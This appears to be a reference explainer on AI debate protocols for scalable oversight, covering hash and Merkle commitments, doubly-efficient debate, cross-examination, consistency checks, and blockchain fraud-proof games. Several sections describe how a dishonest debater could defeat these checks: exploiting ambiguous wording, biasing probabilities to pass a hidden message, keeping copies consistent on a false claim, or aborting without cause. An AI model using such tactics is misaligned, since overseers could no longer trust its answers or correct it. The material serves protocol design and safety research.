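A judge may not be able to read, or even store, an argument with a million steps. Cryptographic hashes let a debater commit to the whole argument with one short string. A hash function turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. A good hash function is collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different texts with the same hash.

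To commit to a message *m*, a debater picks a long random string *r*, joins the two and publishes the hash

c = H(m ‖ r).

The debater later reveals the message *m* and the random string *r*, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare. *Cryptography*, a set of online notes on commitment schemes, explains that collision resistance makes the commitment binding, because changing *m* would require finding another message and random string with the same hash. The random string makes the commitment hiding. Without it, an opponent who suspected that the message was "8" or "9" could hash both and see which one matched.

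The random string is unnecessary when the content isn't secret. The University of Tartu's *Commitment Schemes* (2008), a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a server that leaves its data with clients it doesn't trust and keeps only the hash. When a client returns the data, the server hashes it again to check that nothing has changed. A judge could likewise leave a long argument with a debater and keep only its hash.

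But a single hash of the whole argument would force the judge to process all of it in order to check one step. Merkle trees, which the *Cryptography* notes recommend for committing to large sets of values, avoid this. For an argument of 1,048,576 steps (2²⁰), the debater builds the tree as follows:

1. It hashes every step separately.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes.
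3. It repeats this until one hash remains, which takes 20 rounds in all. This last hash is the root, and the debater gives it to the judge.

Suppose the judge then wants to see step 700,000. The debater reveals that step and the hash of its neighbour. The judge hashes the step, joins the result to the neighbour's hash and hashes the pair to get the hash one level up. The debater then supplies the neighbouring hash at that level, and the judge repeats the process up the tree. After 20 supplied hashes (640 bytes at 256 bits each), the judge's result must equal the root. Joining each pair in the right order also confirms the step's position, so the debater cannot present step 12 as step 13.

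If the step relies on earlier steps, the judge opens those too, using 20 hashes for each. The opponent still needs the full text to look for errors, and can rebuild the tree from it to confirm that the root matches.

A developer that runs both debaters may not need hashes, since a saved transcript is just as binding if everyone trusts the file. Hashes are useful when the judge cannot hold the argument, or when the debaters belong to companies that do not trust each other's records.

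### Doubly-efficient debate

Once a debater has committed to every step of an argument, its opponent only has to find one that is wrong. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras develop this idea into a protocol with a proof. In its simplest form, Alice writes out the whole argument for her answer. Bob names one step that he says is wrong, along with the earlier steps it uses. The judge reads only these steps and checks the disputed one. Alice wins if it is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

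In the primes example, Alice could defend her false total of 9 by writing the running count after each number up to 20. If her count rises from 4 at the number 8 to 5 at the number 9, Bob points to that step. The judge reads the two counts, sees that 9 is divisible by 3, and gives Bob the win.

The proof works the same way. If Alice's answer is true, she can write out the correct computation, and Bob will lose whichever step he challenges. If her answer is false, at least one step must fail to follow from the ones before it, since otherwise the computation would have ended in the true answer. Bob can redo the computation and name the first step where Alice's version differs from his.

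For an argument of *T* steps, each honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than *T*, and the number of human judgements stays constant regardless of *T*. "Doubly efficient" refers to these two limits on work and judgements. Unlike the 2018 theorem, this proof works without giving the honest debater unlimited computing power, even if its opponent has it. The judge must be able to look up single entries without reading the rest, which a Merkle tree would make possible for a judge that stores only the root. The paper also gives a version in which Alice does not write everything out and Bob narrows the dispute by repeatedly halving it.

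Alice can also supply the plan herself. If asked whether caffeine improves learning in college students, she would propose a way to review the literature, justify each part of the plan, and then carry it out. Bob may challenge a step in either the justification or the review.

### When people would judge the same step differently

Many steps in such a review have no single right answer. If Alice excludes a study for a clear methodological flaw, some people would agree with her and others would not. The second version of the protocol treats each human judgement as a probability. At each step:

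1. Alice states the probability *p̂* that a person would answer yes, for example 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw.
2. Alice and Bob jointly draw a random number *z* between 0 and 1.
3. The answer becomes yes if *z* is at most *p̂* and no otherwise, and the argument continues from there.
4. Bob may abort the debate if he thinks that *p̂* is wrong.

If Bob never aborts, the answer at the last step decides the debate. If he aborts at a step, the judge collects many human judgements on that step alone. Bob wins the debate if their average differs from *p̂* by 1/(4d) or more, where *d* is a number fixed in advance. Otherwise he loses the debate.

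The random draw prevents a kind of cheating that Irving and colleagues left unsolved in 2018. If Alice chose the answers herself, she could make each one plausible on its own while steering the argument to a conclusion that would almost never occur by chance. For the draw, each debater picks a number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop the whole part, so 0.70 and 0.55 give 0.25. If one debater picks at random and the other cannot see that number before picking, the result is random whatever the other picks. Alice must also state *p̂* before the draw, or she could choose it to get the answer she wants.

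The protocol hides the numbers by asking a separate copy of each debater for them. A cryptographic commitment can also hide them. *A Crash Course to Coin Flipping* (Laur, 2008) describes a coin flip in which one person commits to a bit, the other announces a bit, and the first then opens the commitment. The coin comes up 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The first person could refuse to open the commitment after seeing an unfavourable result, so a debate would need a rule that a debater who refuses loses.

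#### What one abort costs

The value of *d* depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to individual judgements. The proof assumes a precise form of stability, in which there is a constant *K* such that changing every judgement's probability by at most ε changes the probability of the final answer by less than *K*ε. The protocol sets *d* to 150*K*, rounded up, so *d* = 150 when *K* = 1.

To settle an abort, the judge collects

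r = 192 d² log 100

human judgements. The logarithm is natural, because the proof bounds the chance that the judge's average is off by 1/(8d) or more at 2e^(−log 100), which it takes to be 1/50. Since ln 100 ≈ 4.605, this gives

r ≈ 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 ≈ 19.9 million.

At one judgement a minute, that is about 166 years of full-time work to settle a single step. (Calculations from here to the end of this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.) The proof requires so many judgements partly because it uses a loose bound. Hoeffding's inequality, another standard bound on sampling error, gives the same 2% chance of error with about 3.3 million judgements.

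The rest comes from the tolerance. With *d* = 150, the judge has to detect an error of 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points. Widening the tolerance to 5 points would mean *d* = 5 and cut the number of judgements to about 22,000, but the proof would then hold only for *K* up to 1/30, where an argument's conclusion hardly depends on the judgements. As *K* increases, *r* grows with its square, and *K* can be as large as the number of steps. According to the paper, the protocol saves work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*.

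#### Whether a false abort pays

The rule that a failed abort loses the debate works well against spurious challenges. If Alice's probability is accurate to within 1/(8d), a false abort succeeds less than 2% of the time. If Bob instead lets a true argument run, he can still win through the random draws up to about a third of the time, so by the condition in the previous section he should not abort. He may still abort once the draws have gone against him, since a small chance of winning is better than none, but the proof allows for this small loss.

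Bob is also supposed to ignore small errors. He aborts only if *p̂* differs from his own estimate by at least 1/(2d), twice the judge's tolerance, which leaves room for sampling error on both sides. Alice can therefore be slightly wrong at every step without losing, and the stability condition keeps these small errors from changing the conclusion much.

This assumes that both debaters can predict human judgements almost perfectly. In the proof, an honest debater estimates each probability from its own simulated judgements. For an argument of a million steps with *K* = 1, it would need about 80 million simulated judgements per step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* acknowledges that this may overestimate the power of AI systems, and raises the question of whether the protocol could work with debaters that are only approximately right.

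After training, the developer trusts Alice's answer unless Bob aborts, and no person checks whether the abort was justified. Bob can then block a good answer without penalty by aborting for no good reason, so the developer relies on training to have removed this behavior.

### What a commitment leaves open

A debater who has committed to a claim can still reinterpret its words later. In the primes example, "between" would be just as ambiguous in a written commitment. Asking debaters to commit to definitions as well helps, but the definitions can also be ambiguous. The next section covers a stronger remedy, which is to question a frozen copy of the debater that has not heard the challenge.

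A debater can also commit to a complete argument that is false, and the committed liars in the digit experiment still won 11% to 15% of the time. In doubly-efficient debate, Bob can always find the false step, provided that people could have checked Alice's argument by reading all of it. But finding it is not enough if people make the same mistake as Alice. If three quarters of people would wrongly see a clear flaw in a sound study, Alice states 3/4, Bob's abort fails, and the study remains excluded. The protocol tests whether Alice has predicted human judgement correctly, so it cannot correct an error that most people share. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* leaves open what happens when people judge some of the questions wrongly.

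Requiring debaters to write everything out also limits which questions a debate can settle. A hash means the judge doesn't have to read a million steps, but Alice must still write them and Bob must still check them. The original form of debate could in theory explore a tree of arguments far too large to write down. In the comments on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Elasky gives this limit as the main reason not to copy human debate competitions. If each side must present its full case in the opening speech, debate can settle only problems in the class MA, where a judge who may use random sampling can check a complete written solution. He adds that Beth Barnes, who led the OpenAI experiments, made the same point but thought that in practice people might use this kind of debate first.

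Honest mistakes are also a problem, because in the simplest form of doubly-efficient debate, a debater loses if it gets one step wrong, even if its final answer is true. A debater that averages one mistake per million steps would write a million-step argument without a mistake only about 37% of the time. If it could review its work and fix nine in ten mistakes, that would rise to about 90%.

A protocol should therefore let debaters correct themselves, and the safest time is before the opponent names the step it is challenging, because the debater can't yet tailor the correction to the challenge. The debater would publish a new root, the judge would keep the old one, and the opponent would get time to read the changes. If debaters could still make corrections without penalty after a challenge, a dishonest one could repair its story each time someone found a flaw, like the adaptable liar in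 the digit experiment. At that stage, the protocol should penalize a debater for admitting an error, but less than for defending the error and failing.

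## Checking a debater's answers against each other

A written claim can still be ambiguous. Suppose a debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, and concludes that Y is true. If X has two readings, it may be true but not imply Y on the first, and be false on the second, where it does imply Y. The argument fails on both readings, but the debater can wait to see which step its opponent challenges and then adopt the reading that makes that step true.

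In the iceberg puzzle, for example, the dishonest debater took "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when defending the increase in displacement, and the ice and the air together when defending the spill.

Barnes and colleagues found more ambiguities in the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg". It could mean the volume of ice below the waterline, or the larger volume of water that the iceberg's weight pushes aside. "Weight" could mean mass times gravity or the force the iceberg exerts downwards, which differ slightly because the surrounding air buoys the iceberg up. The phrase could also refer to displaced air. Whether a statement is correct could depend on which reading is used, and a debater with 250 characters cannot rule out all the unintended ones.

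### Questioning a copy that has not heard the challenge

Cross-examination lets a debater find out what its opponent meant before deciding what to challenge. Under the OpenAI rules, a debater may ask a question instead of making an argument. The question can be about any earlier claim, challenge or answer, and it goes to a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that text. The copy has seen nothing that came later, so it cannot tailor its answer to a later challenge. The question and the answer can each be up to 200 characters long. Questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time until a debater quotes an answer.

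In the iceberg debate, the honest debater would ask copies of the opponent whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and the air or only to the ice. If most copies say only the ice, the honest debater challenges the claim that the water spills, because it spills only if the total displacement increases. If most copies say the ice and the air, the honest debater challenges the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes and does not sink. If the opponent later changes what it means by the phrase, the honest debater can show the judge what the copies said.

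The copies might also refuse to answer or reject both readings. The honest debater can then rephrase the question and, if that fails, quote the evasions. Barnes and colleagues argue that a debater that will not say whether it accepts a claim should not be allowed to use it later. They hoped cross-examination would force debaters to settle their whole argument at the start, but thought debaters might still defeat it with some mixture of evasion and inconsistency.

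Honest debaters also use words in more than one sense. A commenter gave the example of a debater that squares *x* between two steps, so *x* means 2 in the first and 4 in the second. The judge needs to see the surrounding text, or the honest debater will appear to contradict itself.

### The claimed rise from PSPACE to NEXP

In the basic game that Irving and colleagues analysed, perfect debaters can settle any question in PSPACE. They cannot settle questions outside it, because a computer could work out perfect play by searching the possible debates one at a time, using only about as much memory as one transcript. Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer could check in exponential time, even though the solutions may be exponentially long.

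The argument concerns a computation of 2ⁿ steps (about 1.1 trillion for *n* = 40) whose memory is too large for the judge to read at any point. The dishonest debater claims a false result and describes the computer's state at the start, midpoint and end. Its description of the midpoint has to be vague because a full one would not fit in the debate.

The honest debater can handle the first split without cross-examination. It works out the midpoint state that would make the first half correct and the one that would make the second half correct. These states differ in at least one bit, so it asks for that bit and challenges whichever half the answer makes false.

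After two moves, however, the opponent has described the start, middle and end of the disputed stretch only vaguely. Exponentially many versions of the middle may fit some version of the start, and exponentially many some version of the end, even if none fits both. In that case, the honest debater cannot find the faulty half with any practical number of questions.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can question a copy of its opponent from the start of the debate. If, for every bit of every state, that copy gives one particular value more than half the time, the honest debater can play as if its opponent had committed to a complete table of the computation, even though nobody could write the table down. It challenges the faulty half each time, and for *n* = 40 it reaches a single step after 40 halvings.

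The judge can read the few bits involved in that step. If the opponent keeps to its table, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If the opponent changes one of those bits, the honest debater asks the starting copy for that bit several times and will very probably get an answer that contradicts the change.

The honest debater also has to know how the opponent's copies would answer questions it has no time to ask. Barnes and colleagues assume that it does, because both debaters are copies of the same model. A commenter objected that two copies racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and not know what the other had worked out. Someone replied that the debaters could share their activations, the values a model computes as it processes text, but acknowledged a fair amount of uncertainty about such details.

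Another commenter on the write-up by Barnes and colleagues found the proof document hard to parse and asked them to state the theorem in standard terms. A protocol designer should therefore check the proof before relying on the NEXP result.

### Cross-examination with human debaters

Barnes and colleagues devised backtracking and teams of two as substitutes for copying a debater and erasing the last few rounds from the copy's memory, which is impossible with people.

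Backtracking begins when an answer surprises the debater who asked the question. The debate returns to the round the question was about, the opponent confirms its answer, and both sides replay the debate from there. Once they reach the end without another surprise, each has correctly predicted every answer it wanted to use. This has the same effect as having both commit to their answers in advance. But a debater who expects to lose could keep claiming to be surprised, so backtracking depends on good faith. Even then, both debaters have to explain their positions to each other well enough to avoid constant surprises.

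In the teams-of-two version, described in the section on penalties, the accused debater's partner, who has been out of the room, answers the same question. The accuser's partner then tries to pick out that answer. Barnes and colleagues had not tested this version.

One commenter argued that a losing team gains from making a false accusation, because a blind guess is right half the time, and called this a fatal flaw. Commenters also pointed out that an accusation lets the accuser's partner read the whole debate, so a team might make one just to pass information to the partner. If each debate allowed only one accusation, a dishonest team could use it early to stop the honest team from making one.

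A commenter proposed replacing the guess with a yes-or-no question. The accused debater and its partner would answer separately, and the accuser would win if their answers differed. The partner would see only the notes made up to the relevant point. Honest partners should agree about anything they have made clear, but the commenter acknowledged that the accuser could ask something so obscure and irrelevant that they might well disagree. If each had an independent 80% chance of answering yes, they would disagree 32% of the time, by this reference's calculation. A debater who otherwise had a 10% chance of winning would therefore improve its chances by asking such a question.

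The accused team could also agree to always answer yes. Another commenter suggested reversing the question at random, so that one partner must say whether the animal is a dog and the other whether it is not a dog. But yes-or-no questions miss some evasions, such as when a player in a word-guessing game keeps changing the secret word to another that fits all the previous answers. Asking both partners to name the word would expose this more reliably, but someone would then have to decide whether answers such as "dog" and "canine" count as the same. The guessing partner does this in the original version.

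A commenter also worried that the absent partner might predict how the debate would go and give the answer its team needed. They preferred to question the debater directly as soon as a word looks ambiguous. The questioner might then have to abandon one line of attack and start another, so debates would take longer.

### Why training might not settle down

A dishonest debater benefits if its copies agree with one another but its opponent cannot predict their answers. Barnes and colleagues think the resulting game has no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides use, at least one side would want to change its own.

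They illustrate this with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of each other. Teammates lose if they play different moves, and they cannot coordinate in secret. If a team always plays rock, its opponents will play paper. If its members choose at random, they will match only one time in three. Any clever way of agreeing on a move will also occur to their opponents.

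In training, a dishonest debater might therefore keep changing its preferred readings as its opponent learns to attack them. An honest debater has no reason to be unpredictable, but it would still have to learn against an opponent whose tactics kept changing.

### How many contradictions should count

The OpenAI rules let a debater ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to show the judge. This makes it easy to create the appearance of a contradiction. (The calculations in this subsection and the next are this reference's own.)

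Suppose the protocol records a debater's answer and then puts the question to ten copies. An honest debater's copies each have a 2% chance of giving a different answer, perhaps because they misread the question. The chance that at least one of the ten differs is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

If one contradiction were enough to win, a debater with a 10% chance of winning would gain by asking the question ten times and accusing its opponent whenever an answer differed. Requiring several answers to differ reduces false alarms. The table compares the honest debater with two others, whose copies match the recorded answer 60% and 90% of the time.

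| Different answers required, out of ten | Honest debater accused | 60/40 debater caught | 90/10 debater caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 99% | 65% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 95% | 26% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 83% | 7% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 62% | 1.3% |

Requiring three different answers seems reasonable, since it cuts false alarms to about 0.1% and still catches the 60/40 debater 83% of the time. This comes close to the rule one commenter on the write-up wanted, under which a false accusation almost never succeeds.

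The requirement also makes a contradiction much stronger evidence. Suppose the judge initially thinks that one debater in ten is a 60/40 debater and the rest are honest. The judge should put the chance of a 60/40 debater at 38% after learning only that at least one of ten copies gave a different answer, and at 99% after learning that at least three did.

The judge must therefore know how many copies answered and what they all said. The protocol should also limit the number of questions, because an accuser could otherwise keep asking until a copy gave a different answer. An accuser that tests an honest debater on ten separate questions, with ten copies each, has an 87% chance of finding at least one different answer, but only about a 0.9% chance of finding three on the same question.

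Ten copies are too few to catch the 90/10 debater reliably. Asking 100 copies and flagging the debater if at least seven disagree with the majority would catch it about 88% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. This takes more computation but little of the judge's time if a program counts the answers. Counting is easy for yes-or-no questions and harder for answers in ordinary prose.

#### When the copies make the same mistakes

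These figures assume that each copy errs independently. Real copies share the same weights and read the same text, so the same wording may confuse all of them. Suppose an honest debater's copies always agree on 96% of questions, but the other 4% are worded so unclearly that each copy has a 50% chance of giving a different answer. The average error rate is still 2%, but the three-answer rule now gives a false alarm on 3.8% of questions, more than 40 times as often as before. An accuser that can recognise the unclear questions will ask only those, and about 95% of its accusations will succeed.

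Shared errors can also hide dishonesty. If a dishonest debater's copies all default to the same false reading, their answers will match without any planning, and the test will find no inconsistency.

A developer should therefore measure false alarms using debaters known to be answering honestly and questions an opponent has chosen to trigger false alarms. The average error rate on ordinary questions could be very misleading. Asking each question in several wordings would also help, because disagreement that appears under only one wording suggests that the wording caused it.

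### Comparing answers to related questions

A judge can also compare a debater's answers to different but logically related questions. Fluri, Paleka, Tramèr and others have worked on such checks for superhuman models and for language models that forecast events. A judge can use them to find an error in a forecast before anyone knows what will happen.

Suppose one copy of a debater gives a 70% chance that a bill will pass this year, and another gives a 45% chance that it will not. The two probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 115%, so at least one of them must be wrong by 7.5 percentage points or more, whatever the right probability is. If the debater bet at these probabilities, paying 70 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bill passes and 45 cents for one worth a dollar if it does not, it would lose 15 cents either way.

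Other logical links between questions give similar tests. The chance that the bill passes by June cannot be higher than the chance that it passes by December, and the chance of two bills both passing cannot be higher than the chance of either one passing. If separate copies of the debater answer the linked questions, neither can adjust its forecast to fit the other's.

The judge has to tolerate small differences. Suppose the forecasts of honest copies have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3 points. The sum of the two forecasts for the bill would then differ from 100% by more than 5 points about 24% of the time, and by more than 10 points about 2% of the time. A judge who penalised every gap of more than 5 points would often punish honest forecasters.

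A consistency check can also miss errors that cancel out. If the bill has a 50% chance of passing, a debater that is 20 points too optimistic may give 70% for passing and 30% for failing, which still add up to 100%. A debater that answers 50% to every question will also pass the check. Rewarding consistency alone could therefore teach a model to make its answers fit together without making them more accurate.

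### Small errors that point the same way

Under the rules of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Alice could keep every probability she states within the judge's tolerance but bias them all in the same direction.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that Alice could use this freedom to send a hidden message while giving the correct answer. In the paper's example, she is asked only whether a bridge is unsafe. She proves that it is, but chooses evidence hinting that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Shifting each probability by less than 1/(16*d*), where *d* sets the judge's tolerance, barely affects her chance of winning, but the information she conveys can grow in proportion to the number of steps until the judge has learned the whole message.

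Holland and colleagues therefore let Bob challenge a persistent drift as well as a single error. For the last *N* steps, the judge calculates the average difference

D = (1/N) Σ (p̂ₛ − p̂ₛᴼ),

where p̂ₛ is Alice's probability at step *s* and p̂ₛᴼ is the judge's own estimate from human judgements. The judge upholds Bob's challenge if the size of *D* is at least 1/(4d√N). Random errors tend to cancel out in the average, while a constant bias remains. The window slides forward with the debate, so Bob can raise this challenge at any step.

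According to the theorem, Alice wins at least 3/5 of the time if she defends a true claim without shifting her probabilities. If she shifts them all by 1/(d√N) or more, she wins at most 1/150 of the time.

The check gives the judge much more work, because the judge has to estimate the probability at every step in the window. With *d* = 150, the theorem requires a window of 256 steps to cover a shift of 1/(16d), or about 0.04 percentage points. At the 19.9 million human judgements per step calculated earlier, this would take about 5.1 billion judgements. (These figures are again this reference's own.) Alice and Bob do no more sampling at each step than before.

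Holland and colleagues designed the check to limit hidden messages. It could also help against a debater that skews many small judgements towards a false conclusion, if the errors all have the same sign. If Alice alternated small overestimates with small underestimates, the average error would stay close to zero.

An honest debater could also lose to a drift challenge. In the proof, an honest Alice estimates each probability from independent samples, so her errors tend to cancel. A trained model's errors might instead all go in the same direction, for example if it expects people to find slightly more flaws in every study than they do. With a window of 256 steps, the judge upholds a drift challenge when the average difference reaches about 0.01 percentage points, so a very small bias could make an honest debater lose the debate. A wider window would make the problem worse.

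### What a passed check is worth

A check can go wrong because a false claim passes it or because the person carrying it out makes a mistake. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, put a bound on each. They study a person questioning a single AI model, without an opposing debater. Let *q* be the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person performs the check correctly, and let *c* be the lowest probability that the person does so. The probability that a false claim passes the check in practice is then at most

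1 − c(1 − q).

This allows for the worst case, in which a false claim passes every time the person makes a mistake. Each passed check multiplies the evidence for the claim by one over this bound. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, and accepts it when the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of accepting a false claim.

Their main example is a conference schedule that an AI model says has no conflicts. Suppose (the numbers are this reference's own) that the schedule must meet 20 requirements and the organiser checks one at random each time. If there is a conflict, each check misses it at most 95% of the time, so *q* = 0.95. If the organiser performs 98% of checks correctly and accepts a 5% risk of approving a bad schedule, the schedule must pass 60 checks. The organiser has only about a 30% chance of performing all 60 correctly, so that is the highest chance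 of approval Zhang and colleagues can guarantee a good schedule, even if the model answers every question properly. If each check caught a bad schedule half the time, five passes would be enough, and the guarantee would rise to 90%.

Consistency checks are weak evidence that a claim is true, because the value of *q* has to hold for every strategy the model might use. A debater can choose a false claim and have all its copies repeat it. The claim then passes every time, so *q* = 1, and no number of passes adds any evidence for it. Failing a check can still count against the debater.

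The honest debater still has to find the error in a consistent story, and may be unable to. Beth Barnes had this problem when she played both sides of a puzzle about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed that without friction it must squirt equally far from both, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument based on Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, suggested it would squirt further from one. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the flaw. Under cross-examination, a copy of the opponent might agree that perpetual motion is impossible. The judge would then know that something was wrong, but not which step to reject.

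Barnes and colleagues describe a similar problem with counting. Suppose both debaters know the total for a very large range but can only estimate the totals for its parts until the parts are small enough to count. The dishonest debater overstates the total by eight and divides the excess evenly each time it splits the range. Its subtotals always add up, so they pass a consistency check. The honest debater cannot tell which half contains more of the excess and has to choose at random. After ten choices, the chance that the remaining part contains any of the eight errors is less than 1%.

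## Requiring deposits that failed challengers lose

In the counting example, the honest debater could not tell which half of the range was wrong. When both parties can run the whole calculation themselves, an honest party always knows which half is wrong, and a referee who can check only one step can still find out who is lying. Anyone who disputes a correct result is then sure to lose, so a protocol can require a deposit from challengers and keep it if the challenge fails.

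Optimistic rollups are blockchain systems that use this method to protect real money. A blockchain is a public record that many computers maintain together. Ethereum, one of the largest, also runs programs called smart contracts, but this is expensive because many computers must repeat each calculation. A rollup therefore processes its transactions elsewhere and posts the results to a smart contract on Ethereum. An optimistic rollup accepts a posted result unless someone challenges it, usually within about a week. The three leading ones, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, secured more than $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (Berger, Felten and colleagues, 2025).

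Other systems attach a cryptographic proof to every result. Checking a proof is quick, but *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022) notes that producing one can take several orders of magnitude more computation than the original calculation. Optimistic rollups do almost no extra computation unless someone disputes a result.

### Halving a dispute until one step remains

The procedure comes from refereed delegation of computation, which Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed for a client that gives the same calculation to several servers it does not trust. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the underlying idea, a weak verifier with competing helpers, one of whom is honest, to 1988 work by Feige and colleagues. It also counts AI debate as a related field.

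*Specular* (2022) describes the version with two servers. If they give the same answer, the client accepts it, because the method assumes that at least one server is honest and that the two do not collude. If the answers differ, the client acts as referee. For a calculation of 2⁴⁰ steps, the procedure is:

1. Each server sends a hash of the computer's state, meaning the contents of its memory, at the halfway point.
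2. If the hashes match, the servers disagree only about the second half. If they differ, the first half contains a disagreement.
3. The referee repeats this with the disputed half. The servers always agree on the state at its start and disagree on the state at its end.
4. After 40 rounds, one step remains. A server reveals the state before that step, and the referee checks it against the hash that both servers accepted.
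5. The referee runs the step and accepts the answer of the server that got it right.

*BoLD* (Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues, 2024) describes how Arbitrum first adapted this procedure. The defender posts the state at the midpoint, and the challenger chooses which half to dispute. To save time, the defender can post several intermediate states at once. Dividing the calculation into 32 parts each time would reduce the 40 rounds to eight. Each party also has a clock that runs only during its turn, and a party whose clock runs out loses.

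### Who pays the deposit and who receives it

Arbitrum has since replaced this protocol with one called BoLD. Under BoLD, a challenger must post the result it believes to be correct, with the same deposit as the party it is challenging. A dispute can cover up to 2⁶⁹ steps, far too many to hash one by one, so the parties first find the block (a batch of transactions) on which they disagree, then a range of steps within it, and finally a single step. In its documentation, Arbitrum recommends these deposits for its main rollup, in Ethereum's currency, ETH:

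| Action | Deposit |
|---|---|
| Posting a result or a rival result | 3,600 ETH |
| Opening a dispute over a range of steps within a block | 555 ETH |
| Opening a dispute over the single steps within that range | 79 ETH |

Anyone can challenge a result within about seven days, and settling the dispute can take another seven, so a last-minute challenge can delay the result by up to 14 days.

The largest deposit, 3,600 ETH, reflects the harm that even a failed dispute causes by delaying every withdrawal from the rollup. In October 2024 the rollup held about $3.4 billion. Arbitrum estimated that delaying all of it for a week would cost its owners $3.27 million in lost returns at 5% a year, and recommended a deposit of more than $3.7 million. At the exchange rate in the same document, 3,600 ETH was worth about $9.2 million.

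Parties that back a false result lose their deposits to a fund controlled by the Arbitrum DAO, the organisation that governs the rollup by vote. Parties that back the correct result get their deposits back. Defenders who put up one of the two smaller deposits also share a bounty of 1% of the forfeited money, and the Arbitrum Foundation refunds their transaction fees. The bounty is small partly because a larger one would lead honest parties to waste effort racing to make each correct move first.

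Arbitrum also points out that the protocol identifies the correct result without establishing which moves were honest. In an example from Alvarez and colleagues, a dishonest party makes a false claim lower down in the dispute that happens to support the true result. The true result may then win before anyone refutes the false claim, and the record does not show who deserves to be paid. A debate protocol that rewards individual arguments would have the same problem whenever a bad argument helps a true answer win.

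### Losing on purpose to cause delay

Under Arbitrum's older protocol, each party could take part in only one dispute at a time, and any party that lost a dispute was eliminated. An attacker could exploit this by entering *N* parties, one backing a false result and the rest backing the true one. The party backing the false result would dispute with each of the others in turn, and each of them would use up as much time as possible and then lose.

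Alvarez and colleagues calculate that this would delay the result by about 2*N* challenge periods at a cost of *N* deposits. With ten parties and a period of one week, the delay would be about 20 weeks. Because of this attack, Arbitrum had allowed only a fixed list of well-known parties to take part. The accomplices stage a disagreement by deliberately defending a true result badly.

BoLD prevents the attack by making each party commit to every intermediate state as well as the final result, using a Merkle tree to keep the commitment short. Only one sequence of states is correct, so each stage has only one correct midpoint, and any honest party can continue a defence that someone else began. An accomplice therefore cannot damage the true result by giving up. All disputes run at once, and a result wins after it has gone unanswered for long enough. This limits the whole process to two challenge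 periods, however many false results the attacker posts.

BoLD makes more work for honest parties, who may have to answer every false result at the same time. *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* instead proposes a knockout tournament, in which the honest side meets one opponent per round. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that a tournament against eight false results could take at least five weeks, compared with two for BoLD. They work for Offchain Labs, which developed BoLD, but the tradeoff follows from the two designs, since additional false results lengthen a tournament and, under BoLD, add to the honest side's work.

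### Flooding honest parties with false claims

An attacker may succeed without winning any dispute if honest parties run out of money first. Alvarez and colleagues measure this risk by dividing what the attacker must spend on deposits and fees by what honest parties must spend to respond. Honest parties eventually get their money back, but they need to have it when the attack begins.

With a single level of dispute, the designer can make this ratio as high as they like by raising the deposit. With several levels, an attacker can make many false claims at one level, and honest parties must then put up a deposit at the level below for each claim, while the attacker puts up none there. Keeping the ratio at *ρ* requires each level's deposit to be roughly *ρ* times the one below it, so the top deposit grows like *ρᴸ* for *L* levels.

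Arbitrum chose a ratio of 6.46, assuming exceptionally high Ethereum fees, so an attacker would have to spend $6.46 for every dollar that honest parties need. This ratio requires deposits that rise steeply, from 79 to 555 to 3,600 ETH. A ratio of 1,000 would require a deposit of a million ETH, or $2.56 billion at the time, which would exclude honest challengers too. Arbitrum lets honest parties pool their money to meet the deposits.

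Alvarez and colleagues also suggest charging more for each additional rival claim. The first would cost one basic deposit, the second two, and so on. An attacker posting *N* false results would pay *N*(*N* + 1)/2 deposits, while an honest party that came last would pay *N* + 1. With ten false results, the attacker would pay 55 deposits and the honest party 11. With a hundred, they would pay 5,050 and 101. The honest party's advantage grows much more slowly with several levels, and Alvarez and colleagues do not consider the scheme practical for the three levels that Arbitrum uses.

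Another remedy is to let honest parties pay for later disputes with their early winnings. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) describes a protocol that roughly doubles the number of disputes each round and pays out winnings before the next round begins. An honest party that starts with one dispute could face 1,023 challengers in ten rounds without needing more of its own money as the number grows.

### Cheaters who collect their own fines

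Giving the forfeited deposit to the successful challenger is meant to reward honest work, but a cheater can claim the reward by challenging itself. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) models a proposer, the party that posts a result, with a deposit *D*. If the result is false, a share *α* of the deposit goes to the first challenger to win. When an honest party challenges, the proposer also challenges its own result from a second account and lets that account win first. The proposer then loses only (1 − *α*)*D*, and the honest challenger receives no reward. If *D* is 100 and *α* is 0.9, the proposer loses 10, and if *α* is 1, it loses nothing.

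A proposer without a second account could auction the right to win first. Lee considers *n* bidders who value the prize almost equally, with values spread evenly over a range of width *μ*, and an auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. The proposer's expected loss is

(1 − α)D + 2μ/(n + 1).

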